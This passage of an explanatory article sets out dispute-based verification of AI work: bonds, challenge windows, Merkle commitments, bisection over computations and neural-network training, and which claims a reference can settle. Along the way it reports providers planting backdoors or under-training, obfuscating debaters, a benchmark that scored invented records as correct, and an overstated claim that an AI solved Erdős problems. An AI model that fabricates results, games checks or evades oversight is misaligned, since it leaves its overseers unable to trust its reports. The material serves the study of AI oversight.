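# Checking AI outputs by challenge and dispute: which claims can be settled, and at what cost

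## What is a dispute-based check, and what does it need?

A dispute-based check decides whether to rely on a piece of work without inspecting all of it. The work is accepted unless someone challenges it. If someone does, a referee with little time or computing power settles the challenge by examining one small point on which the two sides disagree. Theorists of computation developed the idea for weak computers that delegate work to stronger, untrusted ones. Blockchain engineers use it to keep heavy computing off an expensive shared ledger, and some AI safety researchers hope it will let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully follow.

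A dispute-based check is attractive because the referee does nothing until two parties disagree, and very little after that, though somebody still has to look at the work. Anyone who doubts a computation could instead run it again, but a client with the machines to do that would have had little reason to delegate the job. Another option is a short cryptographic certificate that proves a program ran correctly and that anybody can check quickly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a design for settling disputes over machine-learning programs, estimates that producing such a certificate takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program.

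### The scheme

Suppose a maker of battery cells asks an AI agent (a language model that can search the web, run code and write files) for a report on a new cathode material. The agent delivers thirty pages. It ran a regression on the test records of 600 cells and reports that capacity falls by two percentage points for every extra 10 °C of operating temperature. The agent gives forty citations and states that a supplier opened a pilot plant on 3 March 2026. In a long middle section, it synthesises the literature and concludes that a surface coating solves most of the degradation problem. The report ends with a forecast that the material will be cheaper than the company's present cathode by 2029 and a recommendation to build a pilot line.

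The company has an engineer with an hour to spare. Under a dispute-based check, things happen in this order:

1. The *proposer*, the party that submits the output and stands behind it, hands in the report with a *bond*, a deposit that it loses if the referee decides against it. Here the proposer is the firm that operates the agent.
2. A *challenge window* opens, say for seven days, in which other parties can dispute the report.
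3. If nobody does, the report becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back.
4. If a *challenger* objects, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single question and the *referee*, here the engineer, answers it. The side that turns out to be wrong pays.

Nobody certifies the output in step 3, so the lack of a challenge is evidence that the output is correct only if a false one would probably have been challenged. The bond also deters cheating less when a challenge is less likely. Suppose a proposer gains *G* if a false output is accepted, loses a bond *B* if a challenger exposes it, and is exposed with probability *p*. Cheating is profitable on average whenever (1 − *p*)*G* is larger than *pB*. If the gain is $1,000 and one in ten false outputs is exposed, cheating is profitable with any bond under $9,000.

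Designs differ in how a dispute starts and how much work the referee must do. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a proposal for blockchains, describes protocols in which one party claims a result and honest parties have a limited time to contest it. In the simplest of these, the blockchain itself repeats the whole computation as soon as anyone objects, which loses most of the saving in computation. Other designs have no contest period. Instead, the client gives the same job to several providers at the start and calls a dispute only if their answers differ. This is called *refereed delegation*, and *Verde* is an example.

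### Origins

The idea of a dispute-based check grew out of a question about games. In 1981 Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, studied machines whose steps alternate between "some choice works" and "every choice works", which is the logic of a winning strategy in a two-player game. They proved that such a machine, running for polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question), decides exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can decide with polynomial memory, a class known as PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998) restated the model as a game between two players of unlimited computing power, with a polynomial-time referee. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that a richer kind of refereed game can decide every problem solvable in exponential time. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011),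 in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, made the theory practical for a client who delegates a computation to several servers. The client gets the correct answer if at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tried it on commercial clouds. The journal version (2013) is titled *Refereed delegation of computation*, their name for the model, and Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, report that one protocol from this work is now in commercial use. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, extended the idea from computation to argument, with two AI systems taking opposite sides before a human judge.

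### Hashes and commitments

A dispute can't be settled if either side can change its claims partway through. The 2011 protocol and most of its successors prevent this with a hash function.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a string that looks nothing like the old one. Cryptographers call SHA-256 collision resistant because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string. The string therefore works as a fingerprint of the file.

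A proposer who publishes a fingerprint has made a *commitment*. Suppose the battery agent's operator publishes the hash of the file of 600 test records on Monday. On Friday a challenger asks for the file, hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. If the operator has removed the records of three cells with unfavourable results since Monday, the two hashes will not match.

Often the referee needs to see only one piece of a very large file. To allow this, the proposer cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its top hash commits the proposer to every piece. To prove that a line belongs to a log of about a million lines, the proposer reveals the line and twenty hashes. The referee uses them to recompute the top hash and checks that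 it matches the published one.

In *Verde*, the providers use such trees to commit to the saved states of a neural network during training. A provider therefore cannot change its initial account of the run when the dispute narrows to a single operation. Arun and colleagues needed only about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor to hash the full training state of a model with eight billion parameters.

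A commitment fixes the content of a statement, whether or not it is true. The agent's operator can hash invented test records just as well as real ones, and can commit to forty citations even if six of them do not exist.

### What the scheme needs

A dispute-based check needs someone able and willing to challenge, because a false report becomes final if no one reads it closely. Refereed delegation has the weakest requirement, since it needs only one honest provider, however many dishonest ones there are. If every provider in *Verde* cheats and each returns a different output, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong answer. If they all return the same wrong output, no dispute begins.

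A challenger must also be able to contest the claim. A challenger needs the test records to contest the regression, which a cell maker may well treat as a trade secret, and needs to know the literature to contest the synthesis. Willingness to challenge depends partly on money, and *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti and colleagues, suggests that financial incentives might substitute for honesty. If the reward for exposing the other side and the penalty for being exposed are both large enough, a selfish party does best never to make a claim that its rival can demonstrably refute.

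The two sides also need a way to narrow their disagreement, because an engineer with an hour can't settle a claim as broad as "this report is wrong". For a computation, the usual method is to halve the disputed stretch repeatedly until a single step remains. For other work, the two sides narrow the disagreement by arguing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software, in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The writer traces the function through and defends the value. The reviewer then disputes one step in the trace, saying that a library it calls behaves differently. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version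 from the one documented. A person who has read almost none of the code can now settle the point by looking up a version number.

The same paper is mostly about one way narrowing can fail, in which a dishonest party splits an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent cannot find the flaw, even when both know there is one somewhere.

Once the question is small, the referee must be able to answer it, and can sometimes do so after seeing very little of the debate. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) describe a voter who has time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can listen at a few randomly chosen moments and know with near certainty who won. The number of bits the voter needs does not grow with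 the length of the debate, and the method covers every problem in PSPACE. There is no such theorem for human referees. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The last requirement is a *reference*, something both sides must accept as settling the point, such as a re-run of a program, a proof checker, a record or a measurement. In Irving and colleagues' simple example of a dispute without one, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads because nobody ever reveals the coin.

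*Refereed Learning* gives a more exact argument for the same point. A referee has to choose the more accurate of two predictive models, one of which matches the truth. The dishonest party follows every rule of the protocol but behaves as though the other model matched the truth. The referee cannot refute the dishonest party until it sees a true value on some input where the models differ. Skill in argument does not help the honest party, because the dishonest party's story is just as consistent.

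The parties also have to agree on the reference before a dispute starts. For the regression, the reference is the script, the data file and the software versions. Even then, honest runs on two machines can differ in the last digits, so Arun and colleagues had to write a library that makes them match bit for bit.

### Three kinds of claim

Whether a reference exists depends on what the proposer is claiming, and a single output usually carries several claims at once.

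An *execution claim* is the claim that a stated program or model, run on a stated input, produced this output. In the regression example, it is the claim that this script, applied to this file, gives a loss of two percentage points per 10 °C. A *content claim* is the claim that the output is true, here that cells made with the material lose capacity at that rate. A *quality claim* is the claim that the output is good, useful, fair or complete, for example that this was a sensible regression to run or that it helps a company decide about a pilot line.

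Settling the execution claim does not settle the other two. Suppose a challenger disputes the regression and loses because every step of the re-run matches the proposer's. The temperature column may still hold Fahrenheit values under a Celsius heading, and the re-run would reproduce that mistake exactly. Even with the units corrected, the result may be true but useless if the company's cooling system keeps its cells at one temperature.

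The distinction matters most when the program is a language model. A client can have good reasons to check that a provider ran the model it was paid to run. Arun and colleagues mention servers that train a model for less time than they claim and servers that plant a backdoor. A successful check of this kind on the battery report would establish that a certain model, given a certain input, produced those thirty pages. If the model made up a citation the first time, a faithful re-run makes it up again. So a seller who advertises "verified AI outputs" based on re-execution has verified where the text came from. That is useful, but a buyer could easily think the text's claims had been checked too.

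In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues make nearly the same distinction on technical grounds. They observe that the known protocols for refereed delegation suit fully specified deterministic computations whose inputs the referee can read in full. Tools for verifying computation appear ill-suited to judging a model's accuracy, even when the model's code is available.

Their own protocols instead address a content claim about which of two models predicts better. The motivating case is predicting how proteins interact, where checking one prediction can mean synthesising and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope. In the simplest version, the referee draws a sample of test cases and asks two competing parties to report both models' predictions and the true values. If the reports differ anywhere, the referee checks one disputed value and then uses the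 figures of whichever party was right. As long as at least one party is honest, the referee needs only one experiment instead of a long series.

This extends the method beyond re-running programs, and it works because laboratory measurements can settle the dispute. These protocols define "better" exactly, as a smaller average error under a measure that everyone fixes in advance. The cell maker could likewise dispute the regression's content by heating some cells and measuring them. To dispute the recommendation to build a pilot line, it would first have to say what it wants from the line, how much it is prepared to lose, and by when, and two careful engineers at the same company might well answer differently.

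## Which claims have a reference that can settle a dispute?

A challenger who says the battery report is wrong has to give the referee a *witness*, a specific piece of evidence of an error that the referee can check without reading the whole report. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a domain *witness-admitting* if wrong answers in it contain errors that someone can certify from a local excerpt of the answer. Its examples include a counterexample to a lemma (an intermediate claim in a proof), an algebraic slip in one step, a failing test and an internal contradiction. A referee who cannot certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to tell whether one line follows from the line before.

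Marro and colleagues name two cases that lack this structure: subjective evaluation, and claims that something exists when nobody has produced it. The battery report mixes subjective judgements with claims that a clerk could check, so it makes more sense to classify its claims one at a time. For each claim, it matters both what the reference is and who controls it, because a party that controls the reference can withhold or shape it.

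### From re-runs to recommendations

The most reliable reference is a re-run of a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but whoever holds the script and the data decides who can challenge. The witness is a single step of the run whose correct output differs from the one the proposer committed to.

A proof checker is also a program, so a formal proof has almost as firm a reference. In a language such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a form that a computer can check. The author must mark any skipped step with the placeholder "sorry", so gaps are easy to count. OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and Quartz reported that the proofs contained no such placeholders. If a formal proof fails, the witness is the line that the checker rejects.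 The software is public and neither side controls it, but whoever writes the formal statement decides what it checks.

Test suites provide a similar reference for software. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a failing test is the witness. Whoever writes the tests controls the reference, and passing them doesn't show how the program handles untested inputs.

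The published record can settle whether a cited paper exists and whether it contains the figure that the agent quotes. Either side can check, unless the paper is behind a paywall or the publisher has removed it. Exposing an invented citation doesn't require searching everything ever written, because a proper citation names a journal, a volume and a page where the referee can look. If that page belongs to a different article, the challenger has evidence against the citation. The lookup doesn't show that the quoted figure is correct, or that it supports the sentence that cites it. A study of coated cells at 25 °C may contain the exact number and still be irrelevant to a claim about cells at 45 °C.

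Dated public events leave records too, but the records are scattered, and interested parties write many of them. The supplier's own press release may be the only source for the opening of the pilot plant. Records can also conflict. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after publishing them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relayed the company's statement that an internal audit had found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited *Scientific American* as reporting that the withdrawal came after experts detected a significant error. Both accounts may be true, since the experts could have been OpenAI's own, but a bond that depended on who found the error would be hard to award. The parties need to agree in advance on which record decides a dispute and what counts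 as the event, since a plant can hold its opening ceremony in March and ship its first material in June.

No record can settle whether a surface coating solves most of the degradation problem. The agent reached that conclusion by weighing studies that used different cells, temperatures and trial lengths. A challenger can show that parts of the synthesis are wrong or incomplete, for example because the agent misread a paper or left out a large trial. But the proposer can often concede the point and keep the conclusion, because a judgement about many studies rarely depends on one of them. The parties have to rely on expert opinion instead of a reference, and the answer may then depend on which experts they choose.

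The forecast that the material will be cheaper than the company's present cathode by 2029 has a firm reference, but one that doesn't exist yet. The two prices in 2029 will settle the dispute if the parties have agreed on the grade, the market and the quantity. Until then, a challenger can attack only the reasoning behind the forecast, for example an arithmetic error in the cost model, and somebody has to hold the bonds for about three years.

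A forecast that gives a probability is harder to check against one outcome. If the agent gives a 70% chance that the material will become cheaper and it stays more expensive, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Forecasters often use a score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Suppose the proposer says 0.7 and the challenger says 0.4. If the material becomes cheaper, the proposer scores 0.09 and the challenger 0.36. If it does not, the scores are 0.49 and 0.16. The two sides can use these scores to decide who pays after a single event, but they need many events to find out who forecasts better.

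A recommendation has no reference until the client supplies one. The company can say it will spend at most $20 million on a pilot line and wants to sell cells from it within two years. A challenger can then show that the agent's plan exceeds this budget because it costs $30 million, but has no similar way to show that the company ought to want cells within two years.

### The battery report, part by part

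The table sorts the parts of the battery report by how firm their reference is. The report contains no formal proof, so the script's tests represent the level where a proof would go.

| Part of the report | Kind of claim | Reference | Who controls the reference | What a witness looks like | What stays unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script, run on the 600 test records, gives a loss of two percentage points per 10 °C | Deterministic computation | A re-run | Whoever holds the script and the records | One step with a different correct output | Whether the records are genuine and cells really age at that rate, which needs new measurements |
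| The script reads and converts the records as intended | Test suite | Tests with known answers | Whoever writes the tests | A failing test | Inputs that no test covers |
| The forty cited papers exist and contain the quoted figures | Record lookup | The papers themselves | Publishers and libraries | A page that belongs to another article, or a different figure | Whether the papers are right and support the point |
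| A supplier opened a pilot plant on 3 March 2026 | Dated public event | Company notices, permits, press reports | The supplier, officials and the press | A notice with another date | What counts as opening |
| A surface coating solves most of the degradation problem | Expert synthesis | None that both sides must accept; expert opinion stands in | Whoever picks the experts | A misread paper or an omitted trial | How to weigh studies that disagree |
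| The material will be cheaper than the present cathode by 2029 | Forecast | Prices in 2029 | Whoever publishes the agreed prices | Before 2029, only an error in the working | Whether the forecast was reasonable when the agent made it |
| The company should build a pilot line | Recommendation | The company's stated aims and limits, if it states any | The company | A conflict with a stated limit | Whether the aims are the right ones |

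The parts with firm references probably matter least to the company. It commissioned the report to decide whether to build a pilot line, and the engineer could confirm the regression and all forty citations without learning the answer. Challenging these parts, at the top of the table, is still useful because the recommendation depends on them. If the regression is wrong by a factor of two, the case for the pilot line may fail without anyone having to argue about the company's aims.

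### Refuting and confirming

In Marro and colleagues' scheme, a referee with a fixed amount of effort examines a witness and gives one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The referee must be *sound*, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, so an upheld witness shows that the answer is wrong. If nobody produces a witness, this shows only that the challengers who looked at the answer found none with the effort they spent, and a stronger challenger might have found one.

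Suppose that a proposer's answers are wrong with probability *q*, that challengers expose a wrong answer with probability *d*, and that correct answers always survive. The probability that a surviving answer is wrong is then *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*). If *q* = 0.2, the risk falls from 20% to about 2.4% when challengers catch nine errors in ten, but only to about 15% when they catch three in ten. We therefore can't infer much from the fact that nobody has challenged an output unless we can estimate *d*, which is hard for work that few people can follow.

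The logical form of a claim also matters. "No study found that the coating cracks" is a claim about every study, so one study that found cracking refutes it. *AI and Math State of the Art*, a briefing, reports a well-known case from October 2025, when Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that the model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. GPT-5 had found ten existing papers. "Unsolved" means that no paper contains a solution, so one paper per problem was enough to refute the claim. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

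By contrast, no single counterexample can refute the claim "Some study found that the coating cracks." A challenger can produce fifty studies that found no cracking, and the claim may still be true because of a fifty-first. Requiring the proposer to name the study solves this by turning the claim into a record lookup. Marro and colleagues' scheme can enforce this requirement. Besides claiming that an answer is incorrect, a challenger can claim *obscurity*, which means that the referee cannot check the answer within budget because a critical step or justification is missing. A challenger who points to an important statement with no source has therefore found a valid fault, and does not have to prove the statement false. A third type of challenge, *ill-posedness*, targets the question itself, for instance because it has two readings with different answers. Such a challenge could succeed against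 the question of when the pilot plant opened.

Many sentences in research reports fit neither pattern. To refute "most studies found that the coating helps", a challenger has to agree with the proposer on which studies to include and then count them, because a single contrary study isn't enough. This takes much more work than disputing "no study found", though a reader may barely notice the difference in wording.

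Even a decisive refutation sometimes can't be checked quickly. An internal model at OpenAI disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture limits how fast the number of such pairs can grow as the number of points rises, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The model produced an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that they exceed the limit, and external mathematicians had to check the proof.

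### When the reference settles the wrong question

A proof checker, a test suite or a re-run settles exactly the question that somebody wrote down for it, which can differ from what the client wanted to know. This difference is often called the specification gap. Marro and colleagues point out that people who rely on formal tools still have to understand how the tools behave and verify that the inputs are well specified.

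A formal statement can look like the intended theorem but mean something else. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared both numbers as natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up). A statement can also carry an extra assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove. The checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi cautioned that the existence of Lean proofs for the August results does not mean that all ten prove what they assert, though he thought they looked good so far.

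Formal proof is still useful in a dispute despite this gap, because the parties can argue about whether a few formal lines mean the same as an English sentence instead of about a proof that may run to many pages. Examining those lines takes an expert, but much less time than examining the proof. A reader without the mathematics can repeat the machine check, which is why noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) takes an interest in the August release while claiming no standing to judge the results.

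OpenAI also claimed in August, outside the formal statements, that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results incorporate ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. A proof checker can't help settle that complaint, but a record lookup can, because "no progress" is another claim that a single earlier paper can refute.

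Test suites have the same weakness, and OpenAI has measured it in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An AI model receives the description of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. The change counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had assembled the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three experts reviewing each one to remove problems whose tests were unfair.

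OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-verified every issue they flagged. The auditors found material flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of these problems.

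In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced one particular way of writing the solution. The tests for one problem from the pylint project import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A correct solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a change that repaired three, so a model that repairs only the described fault fails. Another 5.1% had other defects.

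A strong model kept failing these 138 problems, and problems with unfair tests would tend to be among them, so the rate across all 500 is probably much lower than 59.4%. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and all of them had passed the earlier review by three experts.

An honest proposer would lose its bond in a dispute settled by a narrow test. An upheld witness proves an answer wrong only if the referee is sound, and a referee who trusts a faulty test isn't. Faulty tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

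OpenAI recommended replacing the old benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. A later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

A reference can also err in the proposer's favour. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which an AI agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The scoring program compared the number of records submitted with the number the agent reported, but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648, while correct records accompanied by a contradictory report lost 0.398. If the parties to a dispute had accepted that program as the reference, no challenger could have won against the invented records.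 The team fixed the program by scoring submissions against the true records, which was possible because they generate the data themselves and can reproduce it exactly.

### A batch with two references

Only some of the results in a later mathematics release by OpenAI had a formal reference. All ten results in the August release had come with a Lean proof, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and Infobae gave the same share in late November. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the unformalised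 results could have faults.

For a proof without a formalisation, the reference is the judgement of mathematicians who read it. Such proofs can still have a very local witness. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals of 7 October to a single sign error, found within a day, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used. The error refuted the proofs, but the theorems may still be true. The withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

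OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation. Accounts differ on how serious the faults were. According to Infobae, The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, said errors had invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected papers.

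The other 719 manuscripts have survived so far, and thezvi argues that the model's own checking must therefore be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more by now. This argument is reasonable when *d*, the chance that a challenger exposes an error, is high, but *d* was probably low for most of the unformalised manuscripts in the first weeks. The summary of contents alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called even that overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In Marro and colleagues' terms, he might have had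 grounds for an obscurity claim, but he could hardly have produced a witness to an error.

Earlier experience with unformalised AI proofs also gives reason for caution. Eleven mathematicians built the First Proof challenge from ten unpublished research problems. Its organisers found that AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten and that two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Those systems included GPT-5.2 Pro, and the October model is evidently much stronger, so the failure rate doesn't apply to it. But the systems' confidence was a poor guide to whether their proofs were correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to prove correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.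 Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

OpenAI also made an execution claim when it told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and people can replicate the results. More Lean proofs would not settle this claim, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts the model needed. Someone outside OpenAI would have to run the model, and OpenAI gave no date for its release when it released the manuscripts.

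## How can a weak referee settle a dispute over a long computation?

Suppose the battery agent's operator and a challenger each run the regression script on the 600 test records and get different results. If the script runs quickly, the engineer can run it herself. If it takes too long, she can still settle the dispute by executing a single step of the run, using the method that Canetti and colleagues published in 2011.

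### Finding the step where two runs part

As a program runs, each instruction moves the machine from one state to the next. A state is the full contents of the machine's memory and registers (the few cells inside the processor that instructions work on) at one moment. The method needs a deterministic machine, on which the same state always leads to the same next state.

The two parties agree on the first state, because the client fixed the program and its input, but they disagree on the last one. The series must therefore contain a first state on which they differ, and they agree on the state just before it. Only one state can correctly follow the agreed one, so at least one party got the instruction between the two states wrong. The referee can find out which by executing that instruction.

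The referee uses *bisection* because comparing the states one by one would take far too long. It keeps track of a stretch of the run whose start the parties agree on and whose end they dispute. Both parties send a hash of the state at the midpoint. If the hashes match, the referee keeps the second half of the stretch. If they differ, it keeps the first half. The remaining half also has an agreed start and a disputed end, so the referee repeats the process on it.

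Take a run of 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion, in which the two sides first differ after step 700,000,000 and stay different from then on:

| Round | Midpoint | Hashes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | match | 536,870,912 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | differ | 268,435,456 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | match | 134,217,728 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | differ | 67,108,864 |
| … | … | … | … |
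| 30 | 699,999,999 | match | 1 |

After 30 rounds, the referee has received 60 hashes, totaling less than two kilobytes, and has one instruction to execute. A laptop executes a billion instructions in about a second, so a job of this size doesn't need the method. But doubling the length of the job adds only one round, so a run about a million times longer takes 50 rounds and still leaves the referee only one instruction to execute.

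The parties have to do more work, because they must recompute states to answer. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Diego Nehab and Augusto Teixeira have each party keep a copy of the state at the start of the disputed stretch and run forward from there. A party then recomputes at most half of the run, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. This adds up to about one extra run, plus hashing the whole memory once per round.

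A cheating party gains nothing by lying during the search, because the honest party's claim at every midpoint is true. If the two claims match, the agreed state is correct and an error by the cheat must come later. If they differ, the cheat has already gone wrong, so the search moves to the first half. At the end, the parties agree on a correct state but disagree on the next one, which the honest party has right. If the cheat's states leave the true series, return to it and leave again, the search may end at the later departure, but the cheat still loses.

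### Executing one step without the memory

The referee now has one hash for the state before the disputed instruction and two competing hashes for the state after it. She doesn't have the memory itself, which may be many gigabytes. But a single instruction touches only a few cells, and a Merkle tree over the memory lets her check those cells without the rest.

Say the instruction adds the numbers in two cells and writes the sum into a third. One party sends the referee the instruction and the current contents of the three cells, which are 17, 25 and 0. For each item, it also sends the neighbouring hashes in the tree, which she uses to recompute the top hash. If the result matches the agreed hash for every item, the contents are genuine.

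To carry out the write, she replaces the 0 with 42 and recomputes the top hash with the same neighbouring hashes, since no other cell has changed. The new top hash stands for the whole memory after the instruction. If it equals the hash the sending party claimed, that party wins. Otherwise, it loses.

These proofs stay small even for a large memory. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), a design for settling disputes over AI models on blockchains, divides a four-gigabyte memory into 2²⁷ pieces of 32 bytes. Proving the content of any one piece takes 27 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

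Blockchain companies already use bisection in optimistic rollups, which are services that execute transactions on ordinary computers and post the results to a blockchain. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) names Arbitrum One, Base and OP mainnet as the most prominent by market share. A party that posts a result puts down a bond, and its competitors typically have a week to challenge the result. The referee is a smart contract, a program that the blockchain itself executes at great expense. Bisection limits that expense by narrowing the dispute to one instruction.

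The guarantee covers only the method, so a bug in the software could still cause a correct result to be rejected or a false one to be accepted. Capretto and colleagues knew of no formal proof for the dispute games in use. They wrote one for their own games, which cover a few fixed algorithms instead of arbitrary programs, and even that took about 5,000 lines of Lean.

### Disputes over neural networks

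A neural network is also a program, so the same method should work for it. Conway and colleagues compile the model's code twice. The proposer runs one version on fast, ordinary hardware. The other runs on a virtual machine, a simple processor simulated in software, whose instructions a smart contract can execute one at a time. This version is slower, but the parties need it only if someone challenges the result.

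If a dispute takes place entirely inside the virtual machine, the computation can't use graphics processors, which often run a network's operations tens or hundreds of times faster. The machine also holds at most four gigabytes, too little for a LLaMA language model with seven billion parameters, which takes up about 26.

Conway and colleagues therefore run the dispute in two phases. A network is a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in which each operation works on the outputs of earlier ones. The parties first bisect over these operations, which they can run on ordinary hardware, until they find the one they dispute. They then run that operation in the virtual machine and bisect over its instructions. If a network has 2¹⁰ operations of 2²⁰ instructions each, the dispute still takes 30 rounds, ten over operations and twenty over instructions, but the slow virtual machine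 has to run only about a thousandth of the work. The virtual machine also fetches data only when an instruction needs them, so the model no longer has to fit into its memory.

A cheat might try to start the second search from a different state than the one it had just agreed to. To prevent this, the virtual machine takes the agreed hash as its input, and the blockchain checks a short cryptographic proof that the machine started correctly.

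opML covers inference, which means running a finished model. Training takes much longer and changes the model as it goes. Arun and colleagues designed Verde for both. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and a procedure called the optimizer adjusts the parameters. The state after a step consists of the parameters and the optimizer's own running figures.

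In phase 1, the referee looks for the training step where the states of two providers, or trainers, first differ. Hashing the state after every step would take too much computation, so each trainer saves its state at, say, 20 evenly spaced points and sends the referee 20 hashes. The referee finds the first hash that differs. Both trainers then re-run only the twentieth of the training that leads up to that point, saving 20 new states at closer intervals. They repeat this process until the interval is one step. A run of 160,000 steps needs four such rounds, because 20⁴ = 160,000, while halving the interval each round would take 18.

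Saving more points reduces repeated work but takes more storage. With *N* points per level, the trainers repeat a fraction 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … of the training, which comes to 1/(*N* − 1). Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for 20 points and under 1.1% for 100. In a model with eight billion parameters, each copy of the parameters takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 20 copies take 640 gigabytes and 100 copies take 3.2 terabytes. To resume from a saved point, a trainer also needs the values kept by the optimizer, which for a common optimizer take twice as much space as the parameters. The percentages follow from the formula, and the timings that Arun and colleagues report are for hashing and for individual models and operations, not for a complete dispute.

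The referee could now run the disputed training step, but she would have to receive many gigabytes and own the hardware to process them. In phase 2 she narrows the dispute to one operation inside the step. Each trainer lists every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, in an order that all parties share. For each operation the list records its type, its connections to others, and hashes of the data going in and coming out. The hash that the trainer sent for this state in phase 1 is the top of a Merkle tree over exactly these records, so the trainer can't switch to a different account. The referee finds the first record that differs and asks both trainers to reveal it. What she does next depends on where the two records differ:

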